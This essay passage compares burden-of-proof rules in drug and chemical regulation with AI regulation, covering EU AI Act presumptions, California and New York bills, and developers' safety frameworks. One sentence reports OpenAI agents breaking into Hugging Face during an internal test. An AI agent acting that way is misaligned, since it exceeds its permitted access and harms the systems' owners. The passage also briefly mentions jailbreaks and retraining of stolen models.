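The burden of proof for drugs has stayed with the maker, but the standard of proof has recently changed. In February 2026, the FDA's leaders announced that one good trial with confirmatory evidence would normally be enough. Former officials quoted in Al-Faruque's *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (2026) were worried about how the shift was handled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft guidance that followed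 in June. If each trial has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a useless drug, a single trial will pass it once in 40 times and two independent trials will both pass it once in 1,600, so the confirmatory evidence has to make up the difference.

### Chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the burden of proof with the government. A company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical but did not have to test it first, and it could go ahead if the agency took no action. About 62,000 chemicals already in use stayed on the market. To restrict one, the EPA had to show that it presented an "unreasonable risk". Even to order tests, the agency generally had to show that the chemical might be dangerous or that many people came into contact with it. Rothschild (2024) writes that companies have never tested the vast majority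 of chemicals for safety.

The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos showed how hard its burden was to meet. After ten years of work, the agency issued a rule in 1989 to phase out almost all asbestos products. In 1991, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*. The law required the agency to choose the least burdensome restriction that would deal with the risk, and the judges found that it had not properly considered alternatives to a ban. They also objected that the EPA was, by their reading, prepared to spend $200 million to $300 million on some products to save about seven lives over 13 years.

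Few people doubted that asbestos caused cancer, but the EPA lost because it had to prove both the danger and that nothing milder than a ban would be enough. It never again tried to ban a chemical under the old law.

In 2016, Congress removed the least-burdensome test and told the EPA to ignore costs when judging whether a risk is unreasonable and to consider them only when choosing a restriction. The reform also required the agency to act on existing chemicals (McLean 2025). A company can't make a new chemical without restrictions until the EPA finds that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2016). If the agency lacks the information to judge, it can impose restrictions for that reason alone (JD Supra, *TSCA Reform*). So although the EPA makes the finding, the company in effect bears the burden of proof.

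The EPA issued its first such findings within weeks. The Environmental Defense Fund (2016), a campaign group, welcomed them but thought the agency had probably started with easy cases.

For chemicals already in use, the government still bears the burden, and courts tested it several times in 2026:

- In September, the Fifth Circuit threw out the EPA's restrictions on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the finding of risk behind them. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, notes that the agency needs "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most American agencies have to meet.
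- In July, the Ninth Circuit's *Alaska Community Action on Tox v. USEPA* (2026) applied the same standard to decisions not to act. The EPA had declined to regulate some exposures to decaBDE, a flame retardant, and the court found that it lacked the evidence to justify this.
- In November, the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to a new asbestos ban that the EPA had issued in 2024. It ruled in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) that none of the challengers had shown standing, the right to bring the case, so it never considered the evidence.

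The asbestos ban survives, 37 years after the first attempt, but Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* that asbestos left over from earlier uses remains unregulated. The outcome also doesn't show that the EPA could have met its burden under the reformed law. The decaBDE ruling is more useful for AI, because it holds that a regulator also needs evidence when it decides not to restrict something.

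An American court was more lenient with the EPA under a pollution clean-up law that sets a lower standard. It upheld the agency's designation of two long-lasting industrial chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, as hazardous, for which the agency had to show only that they "may present substantial danger" (Beveridge & Diamond's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA Rule Designating PFOA and PFOS*). The government bore the burden in both this case and the solvent case, so the amount of proof a law requires can matter as much as who must provide it.

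The EPA has also proposed excluding uses and exposures from its risk evaluations when it thinks they are unlikely to cause unreasonable risk (Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026)). In August, more than 30 scientists and health advocates urged the Senate not to weaken the law itself (SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026)). By November, according to Aidala's *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (2026), Congress seemed likely to do no more than renew the law's fees before its session ended.

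### "No data, no market" in Europe

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to register any chemical they make or import in quantities of a tonne or more a year. Without a registration they can't sell it, a rule the regulation calls "no data, no market". They have to supply information on the chemical's properties and safe use, and more of it for larger quantities. The EU applied the rule to chemicals already on the market as well as new ones, but gave companies until 2018 to finish registering the existing ones. By then they had registered 21,551 substances in almost 90,000 registrations.

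That produced far more information than the American law had, but much of it was poor. In 2018, German authorities reported that about a third of the high-volume chemicals they had examined did not meet the data requirements. The European Chemicals Agency had to check only 5 per cent of registrations for compliance, until the EU raised the minimum to 20 per cent. Companies could sell a chemical once its file looked complete, because the agency did not have to judge the file's quality first.

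REACH also requires less of companies than its slogan suggests. Once a company has registered a chemical, it can usually sell it without approval until public authorities show that the risk is unacceptable. The company bears the burden of proof only for certain very hazardous chemicals, which it must get permission to use. A similar AI law might require a developer to submit test results without requiring those results to rule out dangerous capabilities.

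### Benzene in the workplace

Benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia. In 1978, the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, cut the limit on airborne benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. It had little evidence about the danger at 10 parts per million. Its policy, a restrictive default much like Anthropic's, was to assume that no exposure to a carcinogen was safe unless somebody proved otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve.

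The Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. The lead opinion held that the law required OSHA to show first that workers probably faced a "significant risk" at the existing level. A one-in-a-billion chance of death from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol fumes might well be. OSHA did not have to be certain, and it could use cautious assumptions that risked overprotecting workers. Four justices dissented, and Thurgood Marshall objected that workers would bear the burden of scientific uncertainty.

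OSHA restored the limit of 1 part per million in 1987, with a proper estimate of the risk. It calculated that a working lifetime at the old limit would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above the Court's example of a significant risk. The demand for proof improved the evidence, but the old limit stayed in force for nine more years.

### Provisional measures and the hormones dispute

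European food law allows governments to act on less evidence if they keep looking for more. Under a 2002 regulation, authorities can adopt provisional restrictions when an assessment finds that a food may be harmful but the science remains uncertain. The restrictions must be proportionate, and authorities must review them "within a reasonable period of time". Anthropic's statement that it "may remove or adjust" the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 contained no such duty to review them.

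World Trade Organization (WTO) rules similarly allow provisional measures when scientific evidence is insufficient, but a dispute over beef shows the limits of precaution under those rules. In the 1980s, the European Community, the EU's predecessor, banned meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. The US and Canada complained, and in 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the ban was not based on an adequate risk assessment. It accepted that governments could rely on respected minority opinions in science, but not that the precautionary principle could replace a risk assessment. The Europeans had not defended the ban as a provisional measure.

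The US then imposed tariffs on about $117 million of European goods a year. In 2003, the EU permanently banned one of the six hormones, citing new evidence, and relabelled the ban on the other five as provisional. A second WTO case ended in 2008 without a ruling on whether this was enough, and the two sides settled by letting more hormone-free American beef into Europe. The provisional ban was still in place more than twenty years after 2003. A duty to review a precautionary measure has little effect if nobody has to produce the missing evidence and there are no consequences when nobody does.

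### How saccharin came off the list

American regulators eventually withdrew a warning about saccharin, an artificial sweetener. In 1977, a Canadian study found bladder tumours in male rats fed a diet containing 5 per cent saccharin. The FDA proposed a ban, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. In 1981, the National Toxicology Program, which publishes the government's list of carcinogens, added saccharin to it as "reasonably anticipated" to cause cancer in people.

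The programme reversed this decision after evidence showed how saccharin caused the tumours in rats. At very high doses, saccharin helps crystals form in rats' urine, and these irritate the bladder until its lining grows abnormally. The crystals depend on features of rat urine that human urine lacks. Studies of people had also found no clear link between ordinary saccharin use and bladder cancer. The programme had changed its criteria in 1996 to give more weight to evidence about mechanisms, and the makers of low-calorie foods asked it to review the decision.

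Even then, a panel of outside scientists voted four to three in 1997 to keep saccharin on the list, and the programme did not remove it until 2000. Congress dropped the warning label later that year. People had been able to buy the sweetener throughout, so the mistake did much less harm than a ban would have.

The withdrawal of saccharin's precautionary designation is an encouraging precedent, but it took almost two decades and required scientists to understand how the harm came about. AI developers would probably replace a model many times in that period, and they seldom understand a model's inner workings well enough to explain why an alarming test result would not carry over to actual use.

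### Whether AI models should need approval like drugs

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said the US administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI systems to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. The White House soon softened that position, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026). Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed in *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response* how Anthropic's Mythos model had changed the administration's view of the danger.

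Supporters of approval want companies to bear the burden of proof before the public is at risk. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* makes this argument about the FDA's reviews. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that the US already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours approval, but it treats an effective system as not yet possible and makes seven recommendations to prepare for one.

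Opponents fear delay and abuse. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that officials could use approval to punish companies they dislike. It also objects to the present arrangement, in which the government has used export controls against Anthropic's models without a public standard for what makes a model safe. The newsletter post *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* adds that requiring a licence for a tool that produces speech may be unconstitutional. These are serious objections to government licensing, but they don't apply to a developer that adopts a restrictive default for its own models.

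Hassett's comparison was also wrong about drugs. The FDA approves drugs with dangerous side effects when the benefits are large enough, and Seidman noted that an absolute standard of safety would keep every drug off the market. The 1962 law added a duty to show that a drug works. A drug maker therefore runs a trial hoping to find an effect, and the usual null hypothesis of "no effect" puts the burden of proof on the maker. An AI developer hopes to find no effect, so copying drug trials without reversing the null hypothesis would take that burden off the developer.

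Drugs and chemicals are also easier to study than AI models. A molecule stays the same, so evidence about it accumulates, as it did for saccharin. A model's weights can stay the same too, but people keep finding better tools and prompts for using the model. Regulators could measure benzene in parts per million and count deaths among workers who had breathed it. AI has no agreed unit of dose and no comparable record of harm.

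The most important difference between AI and drugs or chemicals is that attackers adapt. A person who wants a weapon can look for jailbreaks or retrain a stolen model, while a chemical's toxicity does not depend on anyone's intentions. A trial with ordinary volunteers, however large, may miss what such a person could do. *An FDA for AI?*, by Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, lists other reasons that drug approval is a poor fit for AI, including the difficulty of defining the product that a regulator would approve.

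These differences make it harder for a developer to prove that a model is safe, but they don't justify making the public bear the risk when the developer can't. In one respect, the case for putting the burden on the developer is stronger for AI than for drugs. A patient who takes a risky drug may benefit from it and can discuss the risk with a doctor, whereas most victims of a biological attack carried out with a model's help would have had no say in the model's release.

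Regulators could still borrow some rules from these older laws. Thalidomide reached 20,000 Americans without approval, which is a reason for an AI law to cover models that companies use internally or share with selected customers before release. Europe's experience with chemicals is a reason to check the quality of test results before accepting them. An AI law would also need to specify what happens if officials run out of time. Sexton considers the $15 million budget of the US government's AI testing centre too small to assess models systematically. So under a 60-day deadline like the one in the 1938 law, many models would be released without anyone having examined them, while a rule like that of 1962 would hold them back, including the harmless ones.

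## Presumptions of danger and safety in AI law

An AI law that puts the burden of proof on developers also has to identify which developers carry it, because officials can't test every model to find the dangerous ones. One solution is a rebuttable presumption, like the one courts apply to missing people. In many countries, the law presumes that a missing person is dead if nobody has heard from them for seven years. The trigger fact is the seven years of silence, which is much easier to establish than a death. A relative can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person is alive, and a judge decides whether that evidence is good enough.

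Presumptions differ in what the disputing party must do to overcome them. In American federal courts, a presumption in a civil case normally shifts only the burden of production. Once the disputing party produces enough evidence to raise a real doubt, the other side has to prove its case in the usual way. A developer could overcome such a presumption of danger with mixed test results, but would lose on the same results if the presumption also shifted the burden of persuasion.

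### How the EU's compute trigger works

The EU AI Act places extra duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". They must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Under Article 51, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

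Developers can estimate this figure without running any tests. A common approximation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would need 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold.

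The law infers advanced capabilities from the amount of computation used to train a model, and systemic risk from those capabilities, so nobody has to show that the model is dangerous. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission will apply the law, call training compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. The Commission still considered it the most suitable measure available, partly because companies can estimate it fairly easily.

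### What a company must show to escape

*Article 52*, also published by the European Commission, requires a company to notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. Since companies plan their computing budgets in advance, some will have to notify before training begins. A company can argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk.

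The European Commission thinks the company bears the burden of producing evidence against the presumption and must offer arguments "manifestly calling into question" it. A company whose model looked advanced on some benchmarks but not others would probably not meet this high standard, so a model with ambiguous capabilities would keep its classification.

The same wording appears in the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that presumes the largest online platforms to be "gatekeepers". In 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser did not qualify, although they had enough users to trigger the presumption. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to rebut it before the Commission and, in 2024, before the EU's General Court. Some companies have therefore met this standard, though counting a browser's rivals is easier than measuring what an AI model can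 do.

The Commission expects companies to submit benchmark results for an AI model and strongly advises them to add details of its design, training and tools. A company that notifies the Commission before training can submit forecasts of the benchmark results instead. Because forecasts can be wrong, a company that receives a favourable decision must notify the Commission again if the facts behind it change substantially, and the Commission can then reverse the decision.

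The Commission won't accept the argument that filters or other safeguards make a capable model safe, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument in their work on safety cases. The company needs what they call an inability argument, which shows that the model lacks the capability to do serious harm. Its safeguards still count towards the separate duty to reduce the risk.

The company's duties apply until the Commission tells it that its argument has been accepted, so a slow decision leaves the restrictive default in place, which was not the case under the American drug law of 1938. But the European default is much milder than a ban, because the company can release its model without waiting for the decision. If the law has classified a harmless model by mistake, the company pays for unnecessary testing and paperwork but can still sell the model.

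### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific advisers. To do so, it must conclude, from criteria in an annex to the law, that the model's capabilities or impact match those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The burden of proof therefore starts with the Commission. However, one criterion includes a presumption of high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This presumption depends on how widely a model has spread, not on what it can do.

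A company can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation. A large trial completed in that time would probably qualify, while a better argument about old results might not. The Commission "may" reassess but doesn't have to. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

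Article 52 gives this right only to companies whose models the Commission has designated in this way, not to those whose models are in the class because of the compute presumption. A company in the second group can present its arguments with its notification, but the law describes no later procedure for it, even if its model has long since fallen behind the most advanced ones. This gap is odd because a model that officials have examined individually has a clearer way out of the class than one that nobody has examined.

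No designation or successful rebuttal was publicly known by early December 2026. Successful rebuttals could be hard to notice. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but a model whose developer had successfully rebutted the presumption would not be on it.

The threshold has not changed either. France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on local companies, and experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. In February 2026, the Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave low priority to the criteria for designating models, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU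 Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other parts of the Act in July but did not change the threshold of 10²⁵.

The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Three weeks after gaining these powers, it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for companies whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). With so few people, a presumption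 that makes companies come forward is very useful, but checking a detailed rebuttal would take much of the unit's time.

### What the trigger misses and what it catches wrongly

Efficient training can produce a very capable model below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, its main training run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the threshold. DeepSeek built R1 on it, and R1 was close to the best American reasoning models when it came out a month later.

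The presumption applies only to general-purpose models, so narrow models fall outside it whatever their size. The European Commission gives the example of a model that took 10²⁴ operations to train and can only play chess or video games. By the same reasoning, a model that can only design proteins would not count as general-purpose, even if it were very useful to someone making a weapon.

The total also misses most of what outsiders do to a model. Under the guidelines, another company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. An attacker who retrained a model the way OpenAI's staff retrained gpt-oss would need far less than that. Better prompts and tools add nothing to the total.

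Models that a developer never releases are a harder case. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development before they go on the market. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. The Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run and expects companies to manage the risk from then on. This covers the months before a release, but it is much less clear that it covers a model the developer never intends to sell.

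The opposite error, classing an ordinary model as one with systemic risk, is becoming more common. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission does not treat this as a fixed level. As the best models improve, a model must be more capable to meet this definition, but the compute threshold for the presumption stays at 10²⁵. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

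Suppose ten models are above the threshold and eight are among the most advanced, so the presumption is right 80 per cent of the time. If 60 models are above the threshold a few years later and ten are among the most advanced, the presumption is right 17 per cent of the time, and "exceptionally" no longer describes the companies with a good case for escaping it. Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would remove many of these errors, but it would also let through more efficient models like DeepSeek's.

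Under the moving definition, a company could also show that its model was no longer among the most advanced without showing that it was any less dangerous. A model that can help a novice make a known weapon can still do so after better models appear. The fixed baselines that Anthropic and OpenAI use avoid this problem. The EU's presumption is reasonable for identifying companies that should be testing their models, but it is a poor way to decide which models need filters.

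### Acceptable risk in the Code of Practice

Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in 2025, to show that they are meeting their duties. Under its safety chapter, a company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk before it assesses a model. It must then apply those criteria with a safety margin that allows for weak tests, poor elicitation and later improvements. The company may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable; otherwise, it must add safeguards, restrict the model or hold it back.

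The company therefore bears the burden of proof, but it also chooses the standard it has to meet. It reports its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The office can question the reasoning, but the company does not need the office to approve it before release. The Code also asks companies to divide responsibility internally. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Separating assurance from the other roles means that the manager who wants to release a model does not also check whether its risk is acceptable.

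A company can do less testing if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, but the company bears the burden of proof. It must show that it knows the older model well and has no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable. It must also show that the new model brings no materially different route to harm and scores no higher than the old one on the relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Finally, it must show that it has looked for changes in design or use that could raise the risk.

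This is a better rule than clearing a model because it is only slightly more capable than the last one. If no score may rise, small improvements can't add up to a model far more capable than the one assessed. Its weakness is that the reference can be a model that went on sale before the Code was published and never went through the Code's full assessment. The comparison may therefore start from a model that nobody has shown to be safe by the Code's standard.

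A company is presumed to be obeying the law only if it follows an official technical standard, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service keeps up to date. Signing the Code does not create this presumption. A company that doesn't sign must demonstrate another adequate way of complying, according to the text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it avoided the Code's commitments but had to persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate.

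### California's SB 1047

The American proposal closest to a rule-out default was SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. In its early drafts, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by determining that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability, such as helping to cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. In making that determination, the developer had to allow a margin for safety and consider what others might do to the model after release. Without it, all the duties applied, including maintaining the ability to shut the model down.

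As in the EU, a large amount of computation would have put the burden of proof on the developer under California's proposal. But the developer would have had to argue that its model could not help somebody cause a disaster, rather than that the model was not among the most advanced, as in the EU. Whether a model could help cause a disaster is a more useful question and much closer to the real concern. It is also harder to answer, since the developer might have had to answer it before training the model.

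The developer would have decided for itself whether it qualified and certified its answer to the state under penalty of perjury. A good-faith mistake would not have been a violation if the developer reported it promptly and stopped using the model until it complied. This rule would have protected honest developers, but it would also have weakened the incentive to look hard for reasons to doubt the determination.

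Legislators removed the exemption before they passed the bill. The final version required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophic harm, so in a lawsuit the state would have had to prove that a developer had been careless. The bill still applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and Newsom objected that this could give people a false sense of security about smaller, specialised ones that might be just as dangerous.

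### Disclosure in California and New York

California's next law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It contains no presumption of danger and does not require developers to rule out dangerous capabilities. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, counting later training as well as the first run, but developers who cross it mainly have to disclose information. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a frontier safety framework, describe their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model, and report serious incidents to the state.

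SB 53 requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, or for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Suppose one developer promises safeguards unless it can rule out a dangerous capability, and another promises them only if tests demonstrate the capability. Both get ambiguous results and release their models without safeguards. Only the first has broken the law. Because SB 53 enforces whichever default a developer has written down, a cautious lawyer has a reason to recommend the weaker default.

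New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. It banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The state would still have had to prove the risk in court, so a model would have remained unrestricted if the evidence was inconclusive. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban, kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and set a start date of January 1, 2027. Legislation in Illinois goes further on oversight. According to Huxiu, its triggers include developing a model, and it relies partly on annual audits by outsiders.

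Federal politicians have tried to override such laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding these laws would still take a court ruling or an act of Congress. If a federal law displaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing them, the states would lose their power to hold developers to their own published rules. No presumption of danger would be lost, because neither law contains one.

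### A presumption in the developer's favour

SB 813, another California bill, proposed in 2025, would have used a presumption to protect developers. Private organisations approved by the state would certify AI models and developers. If someone sued a certified developer over an injury or property damage, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the plaintiff would have to prove otherwise. Legislators did not pass the bill in 2025.

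Certification would be a good trigger for the presumption if certifiers tested models well, because it would give developers a reason to submit to outside testing. But the injured person, who would have to rebut the presumption, would usually know the least about the model. Even if a court let them see the developer's test results, they would need experts to explain what the developer should have found. Certifiers would also depend on fees from the developers they judged, and a developer could choose the least demanding certifier. If a certifier passed a model on ambiguous evidence, the presumption would make the victim bear the consequences of that ambiguity.

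### Presumptions in developers' own frameworks

Anthropic's 2025 promise to "act as though" a model had crossed a threshold worked much like a legal presumption. The table compares it with the other presumptions.

| Rule | Trigger | Presumed conclusion | Who can rebut it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | Advanced capabilities, and so systemic risk | The company | The Commission |
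| SB 1047, early drafts | More than 10²⁶ operations | Full safety duties are needed | The developer | The developer, subject to later enforcement |
| SB 813, as proposed | A certificate | Reasonable care | The injured person | A court |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | A more capable model, or six months of improvements | The model is above the threshold | Anthropic's staff | Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |

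Anthropic's version fitted the danger best. Its trigger led to tests of the model itself, and the presumption concerned a specific ability to help people make weapons. But nobody outside the company could enforce it, so a customer or neighbour who thought Anthropic had cleared Claude Sonnet 4 on weak evidence had no one to appeal to.

SB 53 has changed this only in part. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the Californian law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Promises made only in the voluntary policy are outside the framework that the law requires Anthropic to follow, although the attorney general could still act if the company made materially false statements about the risks.

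Developers can also change their presumptions much faster than legislators can. The Commission needs a delegated act to change the 10²⁵ threshold, and the European Parliament or the member states can block it. This makes the threshold predictable, but it is also partly why companies still work with a number chosen in 2023. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to rewrite its policy in 2026. A company with this freedom can correct a bad threshold within weeks, but it can also drop a good one just before its next model crosses it.

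Both California's SB 53 and the EU Code make such changes more visible. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A company that has signed the Code must send the AI Office its updated framework. Neither rule stops a developer from replacing a restrictive default with a permissive one. In Europe, though, the company would still have to satisfy the Commission that it was adequately assessing and reducing the risk, and the Commission could fine it if it wasn't.
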